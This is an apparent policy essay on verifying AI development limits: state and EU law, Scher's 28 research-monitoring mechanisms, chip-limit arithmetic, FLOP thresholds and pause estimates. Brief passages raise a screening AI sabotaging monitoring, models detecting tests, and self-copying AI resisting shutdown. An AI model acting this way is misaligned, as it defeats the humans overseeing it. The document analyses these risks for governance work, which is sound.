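The law so far requires much less than this. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, makes large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

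*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies know most about the technology, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three laws cover transparency, safety plans and incident reporting.

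The European Union's AI Act is less clear about internal models. Most of its duties begin when a company puts a model on the European market. Its preamble says that a model used for purely internal processes may not count as on the market, but also that models posing a systemic risk should always meet the relevant duties. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the Act's compute threshold. This notice could reveal a model's existence before its release, but not how much it is being used for research.

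Quarterly summaries are too infrequent to monitor a hard takeoff well. If a takeoff lasted six months, California would receive two summaries, and the second might arrive when the takeoff was over. SB 53 also doesn't require a company to report what share of its research AI does or how quickly its algorithms are improving, the figures that would show a takeoff beginning.

California may soon go further. Governor Gavin Newsom has signed laws that create a framework for independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors. In November 2026 the state government recommended outside checks throughout the training, development and use of advanced models, and transparency about automated AI research (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state also wants the power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors and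 to order an emergency shutdown. These are recommendations, and enforcing such a cap would require something like Lifland's audits.

### Twenty-eight ways to watch research

Controls on chips leave people free to look for better algorithms, which would gradually make the controls useless. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues therefore restricts some research as well. In June 2026 Scher listed 28 mechanisms for checking whether people obey such a restriction. He had three kinds of violator in mind: a secret state project, an established company that mostly obeys the law, and academics or others with few resources. He sorted the mechanisms by what they target. He did not rate each one against each violator, but his descriptions suggest roughly the following:

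| Target | Number of mechanisms | Most useful against | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | State projects, and private groups that leave traces | Mostly ready, though lie detection is unreliable |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Established companies | Mixed: signed statements are ready, automated code review needs work |
| Declared chips | 5 | Companies, and anyone who needs a large cluster | Mostly needs significant research |
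| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Private groups, and states to a lesser extent | Mixed, and company security would probably not stop a state |

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the best hope of finding a covert project. He would model rewards for whistleblowers on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A share of the fine would attract an employee of a rich company, but a foreign army would not pay one. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would probably be a stronger incentive for an engineer at a secret military site.

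Existing whistleblower protections are patchy even for ordinary employees. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed whom it protects. The final law mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so an engineer who came across a hidden training run might not qualify.

If a whistleblower or a satellite image raises suspicion about a site, someone has to inspect it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member country demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another, which has no right to refuse. An AI authority would want the same power, but no country has ever used it under the convention. A government that demands an inspection has to accuse another government in public, may reveal its intelligence sources, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing.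 An AI agreement might do better to make such inspections routine, so that requesting one would not be an accusation.

Some of the other methods for detecting covert projects are weaker. The CIA and the National Security Agency require all their staff to take lie-detector tests, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable. Scher would use the results only as a reason to investigate further. He also suggests sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters for an illegal project or as customers seeking to rent chips for one. Those might catch a private group that needs staff or hardware, but a state can recruit people it already trusts.

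Established companies are easier to monitor because inspectors know where they are. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and an authority could similarly place auditors in AI companies. A human auditor could not read everything that a large laboratory's programmers and AI agents write, so Scher wants AI to screen the code, experiment logs and research documents and report only possible violations. Inspectors would have to make sure that the screening covers all the code and that nobody can trick the screening AI. That AI might also sabotage the screening, a risk that is hard to rule out when the purpose of the agreement is to prevent AI that people can't control.

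Several of the remaining mechanisms would take little effort but are easy to defeat. A company could have five or more employees from different divisions sign a statement every few months that it is doing no forbidden research, much as American chief executives must personally certify their companies' accounts. A conspiracy would then have to include more people, and each signatory would have a reason to ask questions, but competent conspirators would choose who signs. Researchers could also register their plans in advance, as doctors do with clinical trials. Registration would mostly prevent accidental violations, because a deliberate violator would leave the forbidden plan out.

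Authorities could also test companies' models for unexplained improvements. If models keep getting better although the rules forbid the research that would improve them, somebody is probably breaking the rules. But models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and these tests would miss a project that shows its models to nobody.

A review of the code behind large training runs may be the most useful of the five mechanisms for declared chips. Inspectors would look for methods that were unknown when the restriction began. Suppose a private group invents a much better training method on eight chips in a basement. To get the full benefit, it would probably need thousands of chips, and nearly all clusters of that size would be under inspection. The group would have to show inspectors the method to use it at that scale. An authority could therefore fail to notice the invention and still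 prevent most of what the group wanted to do with it.

This answers the sceptics well for any method whose advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did. It doesn't work for a state with its own hidden cluster, or for the kind of method Byrnes expects to run on a single gaming chip.

The last three mechanisms would keep research-capable AI, along with secret methods and data, from people who should not have them. Scher suggests, for example, that developers could limit code to 5% of a model's training data so that the model never becomes good at AI research. This limit would come rather late, since AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies and anybody can download fairly capable models, but it could still apply to new models.

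Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI can do research well enough to replace human experts. A hidden state project would then have few people who could reveal it, and most of the eight mechanisms for finding covert projects depend on such people. He is unsure how easy it would be to verify a restriction on research.

### Private researchers

An authority can learn a lot about private researchers through cloud companies and AI developers, since most researchers rent their chips and use AI models that run on a developer's machines. Cloud companies already offer tools that detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, and similar software could detect forbidden AI experiments. Developers already scan what people ask their models for signs of prohibited uses, and could add AI research to the list. Scher notes that the difficulty is proving to outside inspectors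 that the scanning covers everything.

That leaves people who run a downloaded model on their own hardware. About half of the innovations that Barnett examined needed no more than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. To catch these people before they needed more chips, an authority would have to watch the researchers themselves. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists tracking important AI researchers and monitoring their computers and research among the things governments would need to do for a deliberate slowdown.

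In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been harmless or mixed in their effects, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an extreme example, he imagined that anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and an electric current. Among billions of people, a few would do it, and ordinary policing would reach them too late.

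Bostrom argued that a world with such a technology could survive only with far better preventive policing, far better global governance, or both. His example of such policing was a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software would analyse the recordings live and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who could send the police. He was exploring what such a world would need, not advocating this system, and he warned that even building the means for it would be risky because somebody might switch it on for worse reasons.

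For AI research, the scheme has a practical flaw as well as a moral one. Someone building a bomb in a kitchen doesn't look like someone cooking, but someone writing a new training algorithm looks like any other programmer, so the software would have to read and understand everyone's screen. If it wrongly flagged each of eight billion people once every three years, officers would have to deal with more than seven million false alarms a day.

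The moral objection is that no emergency justifies this much power. A government that can find a secret AI researcher can also find a journalist's source, an opposition meeting or a banned book, and it would probably keep the system after the danger had passed. The people being watched would have no way to monitor the government in return. Scher acknowledges a milder version of the problem, warning that bad actors could use the mechanisms on his list for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He thinks whistleblower schemes carry little of this risk, but that others would need extremely careful design.

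Research restrictions would also conflict with the right to publish. In the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Supporters of an encryption program called PGP printed its source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into a computer. In 1999 a panel of federal judges ruled that the restrictions violated the free speech rights of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own encryption code. The court withdrew that ruling to hear the case again, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. An American law against publishing AI algorithms would probably face a similar challenge, and the algorithms would be just as easy to print.

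One reply is that stopping AI would not require anything like Bostrom's system. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, another page on Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It* website, compares a ban to existing controls on nuclear and chemical weapons, which did not lead to totalitarianism. It argues that governments already regulate so much that banning one more research programme would hardly change their power. Controls on specialised chips could leave the average person's life unaffected. The ban would also forbid governments from building superintelligence.

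This reply is convincing for chips, because inspecting a few thousand large buildings and tracking sales of very expensive hardware would intrude on ordinary people less than airport security does. It is less convincing for research. Few people outside government programmes ever designed nuclear weapons, but tens of thousands of people do AI research, much of it in universities and in public. Interviews, search warrants and monitoring software on work computers would be a large change for them, and the definition of AI research could easily expand to include statistics or neuroscience.

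A government could limit the intrusion by watching machines more closely than people. Scher points out that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring humans, and AI is doing a growing share of the research. But scanning what models do means scanning what people type into them, including medical questions and private letters. The scanning system would have to report only suspected research and discard the rest, and people would have to trust that it did.

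How much a restriction limits people's liberty depends on how much hardware dangerous research requires. Yudkowsky and Soares say on their website that if chips and algorithms keep improving, a consumer laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development in ten years. They give this as a reason to stop improving both soon. If governments waited that long, inspecting data centres would no longer be enough, and they would have to choose between searching people's homes and letting some of the research go on.

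## How long would control of computing hardware work?

A limit on chips can keep a small group from training a powerful model only as long as training one takes a lot of chips. Algorithmic progress keeps reducing the number needed, so a fixed limit gradually becomes less effective even if inspectors enforce it perfectly.

### How better methods weaken a limit

Suppose a capability needs N FLOP of training today, and better methods divide that requirement by g every year. After t years it needs N/g^t. If g is 3, a capability that needs 10^27 FLOP today will need about 3 × 10^26 next year and 10^26 the year after. A group that can manage only M FLOP has to wait

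t = ln(N/M) / ln(g)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

The draft agreement would allow at most sixteen H100s outside monitored sites. Each has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, which is realistic for training, sixteen would perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, or one five-thousandth of 10^27. The table shows how long it would be before this cluster, and two larger ones, could reach a capability that needs 10^27 FLOP today.

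| Cluster | FLOP in a year | Wait if g is 3 | Wait if g is 6 | Wait if g is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2 × 10^23 | 7.8 years | 4.8 years | 2.1 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4.0 years | 2.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.9 years | 1.2 years | 0.5 years |

These are the waits until a one-year training run would be enough, so the finished model would arrive a year later.

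Lowering the limit would add little time, and the wait depends far more on g than on the exact number of chips. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, suggests that individuals might be allowed eight unmonitored H100s. A limit of eight rather than sixteen would lengthen the wait by about eight months if g is 3, five months if g is 6 and two months if g is 60.

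### Why estimates of g differ

Published estimates of g mostly run from 3 to 60. The best-known, about 3, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers pretraining between 2012 and 2023. The paper also tested for acceleration by comparing progress before and after various dates. Only a split at the start of 2017 made much difference, but there was too little data to rule out a modest speed-up. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the 2024 estimate alongside Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4 and another estimate of about 3, based on the falling price of open models.

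*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* arrives at about 6. Anson Ho and his co-authors combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score C, and assumed that

C = k ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, because Meta trained the models in each family with the same methods at different sizes. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

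That figure depends heavily on k, which they could estimate from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a g of about 4, and Llama 3.1 gives about 20. The researchers don't know why the two differ so much. Their full range is 1 to 50. When they followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9.

The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Barnett work. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the least compute used to reach a given score fell. The median decline across scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The post's forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

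Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's figure includes improvements made after pretraining, which the older estimate of 3 leaves out. It also measures catch-up, which is how fast others reduce the compute needed to match a leading model. If the first model to reach a score used compute inefficiently, the next few to reach it will look like spectacular progress. Catch-up is still the right measure for a small group that wants to copy an existing capability, but it is less informative about a capability that nobody has reached.

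The data are also poor. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that companies often don't disclose their training compute and that models outgrow benchmarks within a few years. Researchers therefore fit lines to a handful of points, which has occasionally produced absurd estimates, such as 30,000-fold a year. The post's best guess is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though its author says this guess might change from day to day.

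A g of 6 is a reasonable middle value, but the plausible range is too wide for a treaty to rely on it. The limit of sixteen chips might hold for anywhere from about two years to most of a decade.

### What the sum leaves out

The formula assumes that a better method helps training runs of all sizes equally, but some methods, like the transformer, help large runs far more than small ones. Epoch AI calculates from Gundlach and colleagues' results that g is only 2.23 for runs of around 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s can do about that much computation in a year, and with this lower g they would need 10.6 years instead of 4.8. This estimate of g leaves out improvements in data and in training after pretraining, so it is probably too low.

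Better data may account for most of the progress. Developers now filter their training text carefully and add text written by other models. They also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute. Distillation could help a small group catch up with any model it can download. But if a ban stopped everyone from training stronger models, there would be no stronger models to imitate, and this source of progress would probably weaken.

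Computing power per dollar also improves, by about 1.3-fold a year according to Scher and Thiergart. This doesn't affect a limit expressed in H100-equivalents, but it matters to a group limited mainly by money. With a g of 6, the cost of the computing such a group needs would fall 7.8-fold a year, which would shorten a wait of 4.8 years to 4.1.

The largest omission is that g won't stay constant. AI that speeds up research could raise it, while restrictions on research or a shortage of ideas could lower it. If methods improved twice as fast as at a g of 6, g would be 36, and the wait for sixteen H100s would be 2.4 years. The starting figure of 10^27 FLOP is also a guess, because nobody knows how much compute a model capable of starting a hard takeoff would need. If it needed 10^26 FLOP, the wait at a g of 6 would fall from 4.8 years to 3.5.

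### Laws that count FLOP

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a reason to take the lower starting figure seriously. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and many took considerably less, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

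California's SB 53, as the legislature passed it in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. A company that has trained even one such model must publish a safety plan if its revenue is high enough, but the duties to report on individual models and on risks from internal use cover only frontier models. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations could therefore do most of a company's AI research without triggering either reporting duty, and a company that never trained a model above the threshold would have no obligations under SB 53.

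The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and it can change the threshold without a new law. The threshold probably still covers most leading models, but it too will miss capabilities as the compute needed to train them falls. If that compute falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take less than 10^25 in about 25 months if g is 3, 15 months if g is 6 and seven months if g is 60.

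Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for American laws to use 10^25 FLOP as well. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this would impose costs on smaller developers and give rich laboratories an advantage. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he puts the threshold about 100 times below leading models, which he associates with roughly 10^27 FLOP. Kaplan says most of this year's Claude models are less than ten times above the threshold, and some may be below it. Sacks's concern about cost is more persuasive, though a law can exempt small companies by revenue, as SB 53 already does for its heavier duties.

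A fixed threshold also catches more models every year, because developers keep using more compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year. Epoch AI therefore expects that regulators will have to raise their thresholds or deal with a large number of models. A single threshold can't work for long both for regulators who want to watch only the few leading developers, which requires raising it, and for those who want to catch every model above some level of danger, which requires lowering it.

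A law could instead set limits based on what a model can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which falls as better methods make models stronger. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, since it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. On OpenAI's own curve, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but o3 scores higher on Anthropic's capability index (149 against 137). A limit based on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan adds that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost. He would prefer to combine loss with capability scores and tests by outside evaluators working inside the companies.

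Limits on capability don't weaken as methods improve, but they work only if someone can test the model. They suit companies that admit inspectors. An authority would still need controls on hardware to constrain a covert project.

Kaplan's figures worried some people who work on such controls. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called them really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let researchers publish better algorithms because it assumes inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. But if 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a leading model, a state could probably train one at a hidden site within a year.

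In a reply on the same page, Vladimir Nesov argued that the consequences depend on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Kaplan's disclosure covers only "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guessed that one of them took 3 × 10^26, and that this year's better methods would reduce the compute needed to repeat it to 10^26. A hidden project would also need those methods, which Anthropic keeps secret, and chips for its own experiments. According to 机器之心, Kaplan stressed that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies use so much of it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training data. His disclosure therefore weakens the case for laws that count the FLOP in one training run more than it weakens the case for agreements that limit how many chips a group has.

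### What governments could not undo

Better algorithms are one of several developments that could make control impossible. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists fifteen and rates how easily governments could reverse each one:

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithmic progress; new methods and gains from longer inference; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can survive without human help |
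| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; training across distant sites; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; a less favourable balance of power between countries |
| Reversible | Tampering with monitoring equipment; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |

Barnett's ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they make sense. Nobody can make a published method secret again or recall every copy of a file. Chips are physical objects that police can seize. Governments can change their minds about inspections, though the rivalry between the two superpowers may make this harder than "reversible" implies.

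Hardware is spreading through smuggling and ordinary sales. Governments that expect a ban might also stockpile chips before it starts, or refuse to let foreigners count the chips at military sites. Barnett warns that the absolute number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the total. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If 1% of new chips always went missing, the missing computing power would grow just as fast. With a g of 6, what those chips could accomplish would grow about 15-fold a year.

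Barnett expects new chips to be much easier to track than old ones because so few factories make them. A way to make AI chips without giant factories would change that, but new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. Lost chips may be a more temporary problem than his rating suggests, because they wear out and become obsolete. If governments kept control of new production, the hidden stock would shrink.

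Training across distant sites would let a group combine many clusters that are each small enough to be legal. Both large companies and small groups publish research on coping with the slower connections between such sites. Authorities could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Barnett thinks competent adversaries might evade the traffic monitoring. Lowering the permitted size would mean inspecting many more people and would gain only months.

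A model trained within the legal limit might still reach dangerous abilities through longer inference, which means working on a problem for more time. This also takes chips, and if it takes thousands of them, it will mostly happen in large data centres that inspectors already monitor. Barnett's more speculative worry is an entirely new method, such as the brain-like learning Byrnes expects, that needs so little compute that it would fall below any threshold.

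Barnett doubts that anyone will recognise the point of no return before passing it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, and nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do. He therefore wants governments to act early by counting existing chips, limiting the number of chip makers, and steering small customers towards renting chips instead of buying them. These steps would cost much less than a ban and would be useful even to a government that only wanted to slow AI down. But they would also concentrate computing power in the largest cloud companies, and an argument for acting before the evidence is clear doesn't establish how early is too early.

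### Why running a model is harder to control than training it

Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could, as it is or after modification, cause a catastrophe directly or substantially help to develop another model that could. Training such a model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. An authority that wants to prevent training can concentrate on a few thousand large sites. To prevent use, it would have to watch every server, each holding perhaps eight chips, and the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would fill about 2.5 million such servers.

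The model itself is easy to copy, since the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Even an honest developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove that no copies remained, because training leaves many copies on different machines and a thief might have taken one before the inspectors arrived. Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem. If a developer put the weights online, thousands of people could download them, and governments would have no realistic way to recover every copy.

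AI that could copy itself to new machines and pay for its own computing would be harder still to stop. Barnett thinks that even the extreme countermeasures described in a RAND report, including shutting down the global internet and disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, might fail. An agreement that permits dangerous models but restricts their use is therefore much weaker than one that prevents anyone from training them.

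Controlling hardware would still limit how many copies of a stolen model could run at once. The greater danger is that even a few copies would find better methods, so the next step would need fewer chips.

### The case for restricting research

Because better methods defeat a hardware limit, some advocates want to restrict research into them. Barnett thinks some restrictions on research would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues would prohibit, among other work, any research that makes their agreement harder to verify. *Why a research ban?*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, argues for a ban using the example of the 2017 transformer paper. If a similar paper made powerful AI trainable on consumer hardware, governments would need far more intrusive controls, and those would fail sooner.

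Slowing research has a much larger effect than removing a few chips. If 5% of research effort continued after a ban, roughly the middle of Scher's range, progress might slow to about 22% of its old speed. A g of 6 would then fall to about 1.5, and the wait for sixteen H100s would rise from 4.8 years to 21. Even if g started at 60, the wait would rise from 2.1 years to about nine. The added delay would shrink once AI could do the research itself.

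*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that outlawing the publication of new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, leaving the rest to the police. It concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might share their results through an underground network.

The 99.9% figure is a guess, and it is more optimistic than Scher's. But a restriction can work without controlling what people think, because isolated researchers make slower progress and a law can apply to journals, employers and investors.

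Defining the forbidden research may be harder than deterring it. If better data drives most of the progress, a ban on new algorithms would miss the main cause, and a broader ban would have to cover people who clean and label text. Safety research also overlaps with the research a ban would target. According to the website's page on chip ownership, people who study how existing models work might learn enough to build more efficient ones. This is a problem for advocates of a pause, many of whom hope that researchers will use the extra time for that kind of study.

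### Borrowed time

Advocates of a ban accept that it would eventually fail. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on their website, Yudkowsky and Soares say no, because with enough time researchers would probably find much more efficient methods, or somebody would evade the ban. They guess that holding AI at its present level forever would take draconian control of what people think and do, which they wouldn't want even if it were possible. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if it began immediately, but that advances in AI could weaken it.

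The website proposes using the time to make people cleverer, in the hope that biotechnology could produce researchers intelligent enough to build superintelligence safely on the first attempt. Others might use the time to study existing models or negotiate better institutions, either of which could show results sooner.

If genetic enhancement worked only on embryos, the first enhanced researchers would need about 25 years to be born, grow up and learn the field. To keep a capability that needs 10^27 FLOP today out of reach of sixteen H100s for that long, g would have to stay below about 1.4. At a g of 6, methods improve by a factor of 1.4 in ten weeks rather than a year.

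## Would slowing or stopping the known developers delay a hard takeoff?

Chip controls mainly target hidden groups. The companies most likely to start a hard takeoff are publicly known, and a government could order them to slow down within days. Estimates of the resulting delay range from two days to about a year, depending on which activities the companies must slow.

### Estimates of the time gained

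In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent the time making AI safer. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too simple to reveal much about how more powerful AI might go wrong.

In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

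Because other research at Anthropic continued, Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes legally requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

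The largest estimate is for a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They also work at the AI Futures Project, which produced all the estimates in this table:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
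| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day waiting period | 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 15% cap on compute for capability research | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

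### Why the estimates differ so much

In the AI Futures Project's model, AI improves because companies train it with more compute and discover better methods through experiments. The number of experiments depends on programming labour and compute, and the value of each depends on the researchers' judgement. AI gradually takes over the programming and then the judgement, which creates the feedback loop.

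Anthropic's six-week delay has little effect on its progress. Its researchers and AI agents can keep running experiments, and the big run will use methods that are six weeks newer when it starts in January. Losing two or three days out of 42 is like working at about 94% of normal speed. The delay may still be worthwhile because it gives Anthropic six weeks to protect the model's weights from theft.

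A cap restricts the experiments as well, and it lasts until somebody lifts it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula that gives an idea of the effect:

speed of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × K^0.45

Here L is research labour, by people or AI, and K is the compute available for research. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 66% of its compute on capability research. Capping that share at 15% would cut K to 23% of its old level and the speed of progress to 51%. If AI did most of the labour, the cap would reduce L too, because the chips that run AI researchers count towards the cap. If L fell as far as K, progress would slow to 23% of its old speed.

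A percentage cap weakens as a company buys more chips. If the company's total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as chip sales have grown, then after 19 months 15% of the new total would equal 66% of the old one. The company's research would still be slower than it would have been without the cap, but no slower than it was before the cap began.

A waiting period, by contrast, does little at first, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, but has more effect as progress speeds up. If AI began to improve ten times as fast, a two-month-old model would be as far behind as a 20-month-old model is today. In Ord's terms, the rule sets a minimum length for each generation, which prevents the endlessly shrinking generations that an unlimited explosion requires. For these reasons, elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment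 lags*, would ideally combine a cap with a waiting period.

A bill introduced in California in December 2026 would do that from April 2027, though it leaves the percentage and the length of the wait blank. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) supports the bill but points out that it exempts models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A company could do its research with a new model just under that limit, which might be better than the older, larger models that the waiting period allows. Independent checks on the companies' compute figures would not begin until October 2028.

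On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) say that thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, the error is still large compared with a 15% cap.

These estimates also all come from one group, which is a weakness. Gould and Bostock (2026) got a similar result for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, but they used the same group's model. The group expects AI to be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027, which leaves little time for any measure to work. If that date is too early, halving the speed of research would gain more than a year. The estimates for waiting periods are also generous because they are for a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

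The chips could also be used for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research lowers it by less than one more percentage point. This result depends on a limit on how much service customers may lose, and on how much safety researchers learn from extra compute, which nobody has measured well. Still, it is a reason to consider how a company uses its compute as well as how fast it moves.

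### Does a pause store up progress?

Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would make a later takeoff faster. During a pause on large training runs, researchers would keep finding better methods and factories would keep making chips. When the pause ended, companies could use the new methods and chips all at once, leaving safety researchers little time to study the new models.

The size of the jump depends on how much research continues. If methods improve threefold a year during a three-year halt, a given amount of training compute will achieve 3^3, or 27, times as much at the end. If research slows to a tenth of that rate, the gain is 3^0.3, or about 1.4-fold.

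The table converts these gains into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at about 4.5 points per doubling, the rate Cunningham and colleagues use.

| Yearly improvement before the halt | Research during the halt | Stored gain after three years | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Full speed | 27-fold | 21 |
| 3-fold | One tenth | 1.4-fold | 2 |
| 6-fold | Full speed | 216-fold | 35 |
| 6-fold | One tenth | 1.7-fold | 3.5 |

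If companies kept buying chips during a three-year pause, they could catch up quickly afterward. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so the companies could resume with runs 125 times as large. Combined with a 27-fold improvement in methods, that would be like a 3,400-fold increase in compute. If the first new run took six months, the companies would make three years of progress in that time.

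Without the halt, developers would have made the same progress sooner. Even if rapid progress at the end of a three-year pause erased the whole delay, people would still have had those three years to prepare. Belrose's argument is therefore stronger evidence that the end of a pause is dangerous than that the whole pause is wasted. It is most persuasive if nobody uses the time well, or if safety researchers can learn only from the newest models.

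A real halt would also build up less capacity for rapid progress afterward than the calculation assumes. Researchers can discover the value of some methods only in large training runs, which the halt would forbid. Companies would have less reason to buy chips if they could not use them for training, though they might still want them to serve customers. AI researchers would also stop improving, or at least improve more slowly.

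Restricting research as well as training would keep the jump small, as the table shows, but it requires a government to police ideas. An alternative is to lift the limit on training gradually. With methods 27 times better, allowing training runs of the old size would release the whole 27-fold gain at once. If the largest runs before the halt used 10^26 FLOP, a company could now match their results with about 4 × 10^24. The authority could allow runs of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at first, 3.3 × 10^25 after six months and 10^26 after a year, tripling effective compute at each step.

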